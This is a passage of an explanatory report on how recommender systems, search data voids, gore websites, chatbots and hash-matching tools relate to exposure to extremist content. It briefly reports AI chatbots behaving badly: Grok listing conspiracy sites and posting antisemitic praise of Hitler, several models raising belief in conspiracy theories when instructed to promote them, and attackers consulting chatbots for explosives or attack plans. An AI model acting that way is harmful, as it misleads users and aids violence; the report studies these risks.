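The homepage strongly reinforced the puppets' slant. The top video was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones, although the homepage also showed some opposing videos. Very-right puppets also saw more very-right videos as they followed the "up next" trail, about 37% more by the end than at the start. The videos themselves hardly became more extreme, as the average slant of the very-right videos these puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and on the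 very left it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues consider these changes in slant too small to matter much.

The study also counted suggestions from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic. The share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets (automated accounts that imitate viewers) were recommended at least one such channel. A small share at each step can still affect many viewers. If each of 20 steps carried an independent 2% chance, about a third of viewers would be recommended such a channel (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The list is broad, however. It includes white nationalists and followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, so some of the recommendations counted as problematic may have been for lectures by the psychologist Jordan Peterson.

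The main weakness of the sock puppet accounts is that they followed every recommendation. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what would happen if users did the same. The puppets were also unlike most real viewers, since few people watch a hundred political videos from one side and nothing else.

### Records of what people watched

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers and browsing data collected in 2020 from 1,181 participants in a representative sample. Viewing of extremist YouTube channels, and of milder ones the researchers call "alternative", was heavily concentrated in a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. Many in this group subscribed to the channels, and others followed links from outside YouTube. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations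 for these channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

YouTube's recommender does reinforce existing viewing, because it offers subscribers more of a channel's videos. Chen and colleagues found little sign that it draws in new viewers. Their evidence on recruitment is better than that from sock-puppet accounts, because it covers how real people responded to recommendations.

The YouTube study of 1,181 people has two limitations. Many of the heavy viewers had already subscribed to the channels when recording began, and the data do not show how they first found them. YouTube may have introduced some of these viewers to the channels years earlier, before it changed its ranking in 2019. The sample is also small for studying a rare event. If one person in a thousand is open to recruitment, it would include about one such person.

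### One recommender against two baselines

The findings from the puppets and the browsing records can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the videos YouTube shows a brand-new account are partisan. A bot copies a real user's viewing history and then clicks only on recommendations, and 25% of what it watches is partisan. The real user keeps choosing freely and watches 40%.

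The same recommender has multiplied partisan viewing by five if the baseline is the new account, but cut it by 15 percentage points if the baseline is the real user. One research team could therefore honestly report amplification and another could honestly report moderation.

Comparing the bot with a new account tests for reinforcement, meaning whether viewing history changes what YouTube offers. Comparing it with the real user shows whether that person would watch less partisan material if they let YouTube choose. Neither comparison shows what the user would be watching if YouTube had never recommended anything, because years of earlier suggestions may have contributed to the 40%.

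Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared YouTube's recommendations with the choices of real users. They chose 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right news. For each history, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos as the real user, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history, while the other three each followed a simple rule, taking either the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

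All three rule-following bots ended up with less partisan viewing than the bot that followed the user's real path. The gap was small for centrists, grew with the amount of far-right news in the user's history, and was large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Partisanship did not rise as the bots followed a trail of recommendations further, which counts against escalation. Even after watching two to four far-right videos in quick succession, real users usually went on to more partisan material than the bots that took YouTube's suggestions, so viewers on a binge were mostly following their own interest.

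A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when a viewer stops watching far-right videos. Bots watched 30 far-right videos, then switched to the videos a centrist user watches. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history delayed this change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

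Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, which goes a little further than their experiment's design allows. The experiment compared real users, who chose videos from many sources including YouTube's recommendations, with bots that followed only the recommendations. The users' histories included every recommendation they had accepted, so they do not show what people would have watched without recommendations. The experiment also covered only desktop viewing after 2019 and scored whole channels rather than single videos. Only 17 of the 125 histories belonged to the group with the heaviest far-right viewing.

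*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to investigate why a recommender can favour extreme content without driving people to watch it. The simulation has 600 users, 600 items and five topics ranging from far left to far right. Centrist items appeal a little to many users, while far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar viewing histories and suggests 20 items that they have watched.

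When simulated users picked at random from the 20 items offered, as a puppet account would, the far topics became more common regardless of where the users had started. For someone who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. When users picked items based on how much they valued them, those who started in the centre were rarely offered the far topics and rarely chose them.

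Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then compared this with a world without a recommender, in which users draw from the whole catalogue in proportion to each item's value to them. In that world, a topic with 2% of the catalogue's total value to a user would make up 2% of that user's viewing. They call a topic amplified when the user watches more of it than that. By this standard, the recommender did not amplify the far topics, and on average it slightly suppressed them. The same would happen with any niche subject, political or not, and the paper's example is Japanese carpentry.

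The simulation shows that both sets of findings can be true, and its makers compare it to an existence proof. But they ran it with only one group of settings, and its users' tastes never change, whereas radicalisation is a change of taste. The model can explain why most people ignore extreme videos, but it cannot show whether the few who click come to want more.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found mild ideological echo chambers that came mainly from users' own behaviour. The recommender favoured videos similar to the current one and offered a narrower range of opinion the longer a user followed it, which Brown and colleagues call a content rabbit hole. They found no sign that it led to increasingly extreme material, but it did lead users of all political leanings towards moderately conservative videos.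 Similarly, Haroon's puppets got homepages that leaned heavily to the right even when trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos. A recommender that moderates what a left-wing viewer sees may therefore also shift their viewing to the right.

### When the next video simply plays

All of this depends on the viewer being free to ignore a suggestion. On ordinary YouTube, a person chooses from a page of thumbnails, whereas on TikTok the next video starts playing. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, call the YouTube user's agency "direct" and the TikTok user's "indirect", because TikTok users influence the feed only through what they like, share or skip. YouTube's own short-video feed, Shorts, works much like TikTok's.

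Feeds that play videos automatically weaken the reassuring conclusion from desktop YouTube in two ways. First, a person who would never click on a misogynist thumbnail will still see the first seconds of a misogynist video if the feed plays it. Second, a bot that accepts every recommendation is a better model of a TikTok user than of a YouTube viewer, though still not a good one, since real people swipe away what bores them and the feed adjusts.

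TikTok quickly reinforces users' interests. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and two universities ran bots with different interests on the platform for *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026). The feed typically moved strongly towards a bot's interest within its first 200 videos, which a person can watch in an evening. The more the feed moved, the fewer different hashtags the bot saw.

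TikTok's political recommendations also reflected what accounts had watched, but unevenly between the parties. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 323 experiments over 27 weeks, with more than 280,000 recommendations. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then spent six days on the "For You" feed. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Likes, views and other measures of popularity did not explain the difference. The political share of the feed jumped after the training and then declined, but it stayed well above that of accounts with no political history.

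The study looked at campaign videos rather than extremist content, and the researchers labelled them from transcripts, which existed for only about a quarter of the recommendations. The result has some limited relevance to recruitment because it shows that TikTok recommended material to people from a side they had not chosen.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave 68 accounts an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat earth. A language model used each video's description and transcript to decide whether the account should watch and like it or skip it. The accounts also watched and liked cooking videos as a neutral comparison. They used the feed for up to an hour a day, and most did so for 15 days.

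For the groups that started with only a polarising interest, each made up of eight accounts, the feed delivered very different amounts:

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

US politics soon took up 60–80% of the feed and stayed there. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after about five days. Accounts that had shown an interest in anti-vaccine videos received an average of about two vaccine videos in the whole period. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this, because the main vaccine hashtags are about as popular as the political ones. Deliberate suppression of misinformation is a plausible explanation, but an outside audit cannot confirm it.

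Within a topic, accounts that started on one side mostly got more of that side, with no drift towards either. Four accounts that started with both sides of US politics got mostly videos critical of the right. On the researchers' balance scale, where −1 means only such videos, these accounts began at about −0.7, or roughly 85% against 15%, and moved to about −0.8. This tilt is the opposite of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024. The accounts ran in January 2026, and events in the news may explain the difference. Either way, a skew measured in one year can't be assumed to hold in others.

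The smallest study, *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), produced the most worrying results. The researchers set up ten accounts on ten blank phones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts, and posed as boys of 16 and 18. They were studying the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups and influencers, of whom Andrew Tate is the best known. On each platform, they used two accounts to search for manosphere figures and two to search for topics such as football, gaming and gym tips, and made no searches on the fifth. A researcher then scrolled through eight rounds of 50 videos on each phone.

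All the accounts that searched, including the football ones, were shown manosphere videos within 26 minutes. On Shorts, the 18-year-old's account with ordinary interests was shown one after two minutes, probably before its first search. By the last round, after two to three hours of viewing, 76% of TikTok's recommendations and 78% of Shorts' were in the researchers' "toxic" category, mostly videos about dominant masculinity or against feminism. Over the whole test, such videos made up a slightly larger share of recommendations for the TikTok accounts with ordinary interests (36.6%) than for those that had looked for them (32.5%).

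The researcher watched and liked every problematic video that appeared, even on the football accounts, so those accounts came to represent boys who like every manosphere video they see rather than boys with no interest in the manosphere. The study had no account that searched for football and swiped Tate away, which is the case a parent would most want to know about. The early encounters are stronger evidence than the last-round figures of 76% and 78%, because they came before the likes had much chance to build up. The study also used only ten phones, and its "toxic" category ranges from open misogyny to advice on being an "alpha male", only part of which would count as extremist content.

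Together, the study and Pecher's audit suggest that the topic matters as much as the format. Both teams engaged with harmless videos as well as contentious ones. Cooking videos displaced flat-earth videos in the recommendations, but football videos did not displace manosphere content. Platforms may suppress vaccine and climate misinformation more actively than misogynist self-help, or there may be far more misogynist self-help to recommend. Baker and colleagues also cite a 2022 test by the charity Reset Australia in which Shorts responded to viewing more strongly than ordinary YouTube and recommended more extreme videos sooner. But Pecher and colleagues cite an audit of Shorts in which accounts interested in the Taiwanese election soon got mostly entertainment. Findings from long YouTube videos therefore cannot be assumed to apply to short ones, but short-video feeds do not necessarily make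 things worse.

### Reinforcement, escalation and recruitment

Reinforcement is well established. Audits found it on YouTube's homepage and on TikTok, for both politics and ordinary hobbies, and Chen and colleagues found it in the suggestions users saw after subscribing to a channel. It does not always happen, as the flat-earth accounts show. It is the least alarming of the three claims because it begins with something the user did.

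Most evidence on desktop YouTube since 2019 does not show recommendations leading people to steadily more extreme videos. Tests with sock-puppet accounts and counterfactual bots, along with a 2026 audit by Brown and colleagues, found either no such increase or one too small to matter. Whether it happened before 2019, when Chaslot and Tufekci described rabbit holes, will probably remain unknown, because nobody outside the company can rerun the old system. Some commenters did move to the alt-right, but they may equally have been led there by the recommender or have looked for more on their own.

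It is largely untested whether short-video feeds lead people to progressively harsher material. The audits counted how many videos belonged to a category, so a figure such as 76% manosphere videos doesn't show that each video was harsher than the last. There is reason to suspect some escalation, because feeds rank by engagement and hostile posts attract it. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025), an analysis of 51,680 political videos, found that toxic and partisan ones drew more reactions. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one and found that the engagement-based feed amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side. Both studies concern partisan hostility, and it is unknown whether engagement ranking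 also amplifies calls for violence, which platforms try to remove altogether.

Recommendation algorithms do introduce people to extremist content, but such recommendations make up a small part of what people see, at least on YouTube. A third of Haroon's simulated centrist accounts encountered at least one channel on a broad list of problematic channels, and ordinary teenage accounts encountered manosphere content within minutes. Among real YouTube users, people who had not subscribed to such channels rarely saw or followed recommendations to them, though a small share of YouTube's users can still be a lot of people. No study has followed these people from a first accidental video to a subscription, the step on which the claim of algorithmic recruitment depends.

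How people reach extremist content also affects how much removal protects them. Subscribers to an extremist channel are the viewers most likely to look for another copy once the platform deletes a video, so in the earlier formula, N × s × (1 − c) × p, c is high for them and removal protects few. Someone who came across the video by chance in a feed will probably never look for it again, so c is close to zero and removal works almost perfectly. However, the survey by Schumann and colleagues suggests that p may also be very low for that person.

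## What part do search engines and links from other sites play?

Some of the YouTube users whom Chen and colleagues studied reached extremist channels through links on other websites rather than YouTube's recommendations. Search engines are another route, and the words people search for often already reflect a viewpoint. Someone who types "vaccine side effects" will get different pages from someone who types "vaccine cover-up", although both may believe they are asking an open question.

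### How a rare phrase leads to extremist pages

A search engine can only rank pages that exist, so some searches return few relevant pages or only bad ones. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call these searches *Data Voids* in their paper of that name. Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and boyd worked at Microsoft's research arm. Extremists can exploit a data void in five steps.

1. They write pages around a phrase that hardly anyone else uses.
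2. They put the phrase where curious people will come across it, such as a talk radio show or a Wikipedia entry.
3. Someone types it into a search engine. Few other pages contain the phrase, so the extremists' pages rise to the top.
4. The searcher reads the first page of results and stops. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries lead to a second page.
5. As more people search for the phrase, the search engine becomes more likely to suggest it to others who have typed only the first few words.

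Suppose 5,000 pages use a common phrase about crime and eight use a rare one (these numbers are invented). If a group then publishes ten pages containing both phrases, it will have written about 0.2% of the pages that use the common phrase and more than half of those that use the rare one.

Golebiewski and boyd's main example is the white supremacist who shot dead nine African American churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. He wrote in his manifesto that he had read the Wikipedia article about Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager shot dead in Florida in 2012, and decided that the killer was in the right. This prompted his first search, for "black on white crime" on Google. The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about murders of white people by Black people. "I have never been the same since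 that day", he wrote.

This account comes from the attacker himself, in a text he wrote for the public, and nobody can check how much the search changed him. He had also taken a side before he searched. But his story fits the mechanism, because according to Golebiewski and boyd, only white supremacist communities were making websites that used the phrase. After the murders, news coverage gave search engines better pages to return, and white nationalists moved to a reworded phrase. Golebiewski and boyd conclude that a search company cannot close a void by deleting bad pages, because new bad pages will replace them unless someone writes good ones.

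Breaking news can create a void in search results for a few hours. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit linked the town and the gunman to "Antifa", the left-wing anti-fascist movement, and within hours the claim had reached the first page of results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut off the attribution.

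In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) estimated how common low-quality data voids are. They collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, often in posts urging others to search for them, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google showed a banner warning that the results might be unreliable for 301 queries in the first round and for none in the last. It may have dropped the banner, since many of the same queries still returned poor sites. A model that the researchers trained to recognise low-quality voids found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked, or 0.44% to 1.16% of the queries.

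That would be roughly 6,000 to 16,000 queries out of 1.4 million. The figure covers unreliable websites of all kinds, including health misinformation and QAnon, and only a small part concerns extremist content. The banner never appeared when a query limited the search to one named site, even if that site was Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

### What Google showed and what people chose

Google showed partisans less from their own side than they chose for themselves during the US elections of 2018 and 2020, according to *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), later published in *Nature*. This is evidence against the idea that search engines push people towards extreme sources. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The researchers also recorded which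 results people followed and which sites they visited by any route. They had saved search results from 276 participants in 2018 and 459 in 2020.

Each news site received a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
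| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news visits, by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about as wide as that between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, while the gap in what they read overall was about as wide as that between Fox News and the more right-wing Breitbart. The small differences in search results largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's queries, age and other characteristics.

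Search results also rarely included unreliable news. For the average participant, at least one unreliable news site appeared on 2.05% of result pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020. In 2020, 7.2% of participants accounted for 90% of the visits to such sites that began on Google. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google* quotes the researchers as saying Google contributed little compared with people going straight to their preferred sites or following links from elsewhere.

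This is good evidence that Google did not create partisan bubbles for ordinary news readers. It is much weaker evidence about extremism, because the study scored news sites, not propaganda, and covered only desktop computers. Its few hundred volunteers are also unlikely to include anyone like the Charleston attacker. The study treated the query as the user's own choice, but in a data void someone else may have supplied the words.

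### Searching to check a false story

Teachers and governments often advise people to look up a doubtful story online, but searching can make people more likely to believe a false one. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this in five experiments with American adults between late 2019 and late 2021, published as *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They picked popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and six professional fact-checkers judged whether each was true. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half of the participants to search online before rating the articles. Searching raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%.

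In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had rated one true changed their answer to false. The effect was about the same when new participants searched for the same articles three to six months later, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

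The fifth experiment suggests why. Participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded their searches and the results. The effect was larger, at 10.7 points, and was concentrated among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites. Those who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false story than people who had not searched. The researchers did not assign the search results at random, so this comparison cannot prove that unreliable results caused the false beliefs.

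The queries closely fit the theory of data voids. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". When people copied the article's wording and included "engineered" in their searches for "famine", 63% of the searches returned an unreliable site. None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

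Searching also often made people more likely to believe true stories, especially ones from low-quality sources. The fact-checkers disagreed with one another fairly often, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a more secure verdict, the effect on false stories was no longer statistically significant in two of the first four experiments. A much smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found that searching lowered trust in misleading videos. Its 104 participants rated the videos' credibility at 2.2 on average before searching and 1.9 afterwards. They had little faith in the videos to begin with, and searching may confirm whatever people already think, including their doubts.

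Neither study used extremist content, and believing a news story is not the same as supporting violence. But conspiracy movements such as QAnon tell followers to "do the research" themselves, and Aslett's results suggest that this advice can help them recruit believers.

### Gore websites

Links and searches also lead to websites where nobody removes terrorist content. Gore websites host videos of real killings and injuries. *Gore and Violent Extremism* (Fisher and Bradley, 2025), a report from VOX-Pol, a network of researchers on online extremism, says that searches of 24 such sites found more than 12,000 examples of terrorist material. The largest share came from Islamic State. *Progress Without Compass* (2026), from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, describes the examples as "non-unique", so the total counts copies, not different videos.

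The sites do little to hide this material or keep it out. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, 19 of the 24 offered terrorism as a topic for visitors to browse. Half of the sites had no public rules on content, and the other half's rules did not mention terrorism. Most also let visitors download videos or share them on social media.

The number of people who watch is uncertain. Fisher and Bradley found hundreds of copies of the livestreams that far-right attackers made in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, with tens of thousands of views in total, but UNICRI's summary of the same findings gives hundreds of thousands. *Gore and violent extremism*, a separate study of ten gore sites by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank on extremism, also reports hundreds of thousands of views. It found the Christchurch video on seven of the ten sites and more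 than 400 Islamic State videos on one. Even the higher figure for the livestreams is far below the number of visits to the 24 sites, which together receive about a million a month from the UK alone, mostly from young men. Most visitors therefore probably come for something else.

Most of them arrive without going through a social media platform. Fisher and Bradley found that people mainly went straight to a site's address, which suggests that they were returning or had received a link, or came from pornography sites. VOX-Pol's *Visits to Gore Sites Driven by Searches for Graphic Footage*, a follow-up by the same research group, breaks down the traffic to the 21 sites still active in 2025:

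| Route to the site | Share of visitors |
|---|---|
| Direct (typed address, clicked link) | 51% |
| Search engines | 40% |
| Social media | 7.4% |

If social media companies blocked every link to these sites, they would cut off only about one visitor in 13, plus however many of the "direct" visitors had clicked a link in a private message. A search engine could affect up to 40% of visitors by ranking the sites lower. VOX-Pol recommends that search companies do this, and some companies already redirect certain searches to other material.

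A platform can moderate only its own pages. If it deletes an attack video within minutes, a gore site can still host a copy, which anyone can download and upload to the platform again. Quick deletion therefore does little to stop people who want to see the video and know where to look.

The fatal shooting of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 offered a rough test of whether deletion drives viewers to gore sites. People looking for the footage raised traffic to the 21 sites by 110% over two days. The footage was graphic rather than extremist, but the average visitor opened ten pages and may therefore have come across terrorist videos without looking for them. Traffic surged while the footage was still spreading on social media and returned to normal by 12 September, when companies were removing it. VOX-Pol takes this as a sign that removal did not drive people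 to gore sites. The evidence is weak, because interest in the footage may have faded after two days and hidden any such effect.

### Chatbots and AI summaries

People increasingly ask AI chatbots questions or read the AI-written summaries above their search results. Tests of these tools are recent, and few cover extremist content.

In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. NPR counted ordinary results as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than ordinary results, although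 Google's did much better than Bing's. Google objected that such queries are rare and unrepresentative.

Data voids affect chatbots too. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Users may also find it harder to notice an unfamiliar site in a chatbot's answer than in search results, because the chatbot can blend the site's content into fluent text.

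Conspiracy theories are more closely related to radicalisation. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as casually curious users and asked seven chatbot versions about nine theories in November 2024. One was the "Great Replacement", the racist claim of a plot to replace white populations. The chatbots mostly countered the theories with facts, and they explicitly expressed disapproval of the Great Replacement more often than of most others. The exception was Grok, the chatbot built into X, particularly in a joking "Fun Mode" that its maker has since removed from the menu. It listed websites that promote the "inside job" theory when asked about the attacks of 11 September. The researchers asked only single questions, so they did not test how the chatbots respond to a believer who keeps pressing, and companies have updated the chatbots many times since.

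Chatbots can also persuade people when instructed to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version was almost as persuasive in both directions. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points.

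Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods brought people's belief below its starting level. These experiments show what a propagandist could do with a chatbot, but not what a chatbot would tell a curious user without instructions to mislead.

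The largest test that directly covers extremist content is by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Researchers ran more than 25,000 chats for ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). In one task, they asked for talking points supporting an article that denied the Holocaust, and a model scored higher if it refused and explained why. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* gives the overall scores out of 100: 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. The test also covers hostility to Zionism, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model promotes violence or hatred.

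None of these tests recorded ordinary users' conversations, so they don't show how many people encounter extremist claims through a chatbot, or whether any came to support violence as a result. Few cases have been documented. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X that included praise of Adolf Hitler, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. X could find and delete those public posts, but only the company that runs a chatbot can filter its answers in private chats.

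In other cases, attackers used chatbots to plan. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a man who used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. It also describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at his school that May. These cases do not show that the chatbots gave the attackers their motives.

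## How does software detect extremist content?

To remove an extremist video early, a platform must first find it among everything else that users upload. By 2023, YouTube users were uploading more than 500 hours of video every minute, according to Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*. To see all of it once, 30,000 people would have to be watching at any given moment. Platforms therefore use software for the first search. The software can compare uploads with known banned files, which researchers call matching, and estimate whether new material breaks a rule, which they call classification.

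Matching can catch a file at upload, before anyone has seen it, but only if the file is already in a database of known material. A newly filmed attack video or a newly written manifesto won't be in one, so a trained model or a person has to judge it, and either can be wrong.

### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

A hash is a short string, calculated from a file, that identifies the file like a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same hash, so a platform can keep a list of the hashes of banned files without keeping the files themselves. When someone uploads a video, the platform calculates its hash and looks for it on the list.

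An exact (or cryptographic) hash changes completely if the file changes at all. Two files with the same exact hash are almost certainly identical, so false alarms are negligible. But exact hashes can find only identical files.

A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper by the UK's communications regulator, works through a simplified version.

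1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it.
2. It divides the picture into a grid of five by five squares and averages the shade in each.
3. It gives each square a 0 or a 1, depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than the average of all 25.
4. It joins the 25 digits into one string, which is the hash.

A smaller copy of the picture has nearly the same pattern of light and dark, and so nearly the same hash.

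Facebook published a more refined method called PDQ in 2019, along with a counterpart for video. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that other companies can use both. PDQ describes the light and dark areas of a picture as a set of overlapping waves and condenses them into 256 bits (ones and zeros). To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their bits differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. Lib.rs' *PDQ Hash*, the documentation for one version of the software, uses only 16 bits to make the comparison easier to follow, as does the invented example below.

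| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the banned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Banned picture | 1011 0010 1100 0111 | – |
| Near-identical copy | 1011 0110 1100 0111 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 0011 1010 1101 | 8 |

PDQ's instructions, as quoted on the software package catalogue pkg.go.dev, recommend treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of the 256 bits. That is just under one bit in eight, or at most one bit in a 16-bit string, so the copy in the table matches and the unrelated picture does not.

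The limit of 31 is cautious. If the bits of two unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, like coin tosses, the pictures would differ in about 128 of the 256 places, with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 31 would be 12 standard deviations below that average, which in practice would never happen. Real pictures are less random than coin tosses, because many share the same layout of light and dark. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two similar photographs of different hamburgers might, because the hash records how the whole picture looks, not what it shows.

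Platforms can choose a different matching limit. A looser one finds more true copies but also more harmless lookalikes. Altered copies can still escape matching. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the first 24 hours, it blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 after users had posted them.

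Some large platforms have used only exact hashes to match known terrorist material. When Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked Google how it had looked for such material between April 2023 and February 2024, Google named two exact methods for YouTube. eSafety criticised these methods because they could not detect variations. According to its *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025), Google later added that YouTube had also used classifiers, which found variations of known material as well as new material. A platform may therefore be able to detect more than its matching tools alone can.

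### The industry's shared database

A company that has only its own list of banned files can't recognise a video that has appeared only on other sites. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), now an independent non-profit organisation, and built a shared database of hashes. When a moderator at one company finds a video that qualifies as terrorist content, the company adds its hash to the database. If someone later uploads the video to another member's platform, that platform's software finds the matching hash, and the company decides under its own rules what to do. Adding a hash does not remove anything from other members' sites, and the companies do not exchange the video or any user data.

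The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. Those hashes represented about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts), or about six hashes per item. Members had added roughly 123,500 hashes since the previous report.

GIFCT had 39 members by then, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, all of which joined in 2025. X, a founding member as Twitter, left the same year to concentrate on its own safety work. Members do not necessarily use the database. GIFCT lists 23 services that have connected to it or are doing so, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Dropbox, but not TikTok.

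GIFCT at first accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covered al-Qaeda, Islamic State (ISIS) and associated groups but not far-right propaganda. In 2019, the year of the Christchurch attack, it added footage filmed or livestreamed by attackers. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents. Its criteria are meant to cover severe material on which members broadly agree.

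About 92% of the hashes have a label for the type of content. Of these labels, 76% are for glorification of terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. The officials and moderators interviewed by the EU's rights agency had the most trouble with the concept of glorification. A hash therefore passes one company's judgement on to the others, although they can review the content themselves before they act. Members can comment on each other's hashes, but only about 2% of hashes have any feedback. Nearly all of that feedback agrees with the label, which is weak evidence that the labels on those hashes are right and no evidence about the rest.

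Another label links about 13% of the hashes to particular attacks. The largest group, almost 120,000 hashes, relates to the killing of one man in Udaipur, India, in 2022. The second largest, about 91,000, relates to the Christchurch attacks. These totals probably reflect how many versions of the footage members came across, since they don't correspond to the number of victims.

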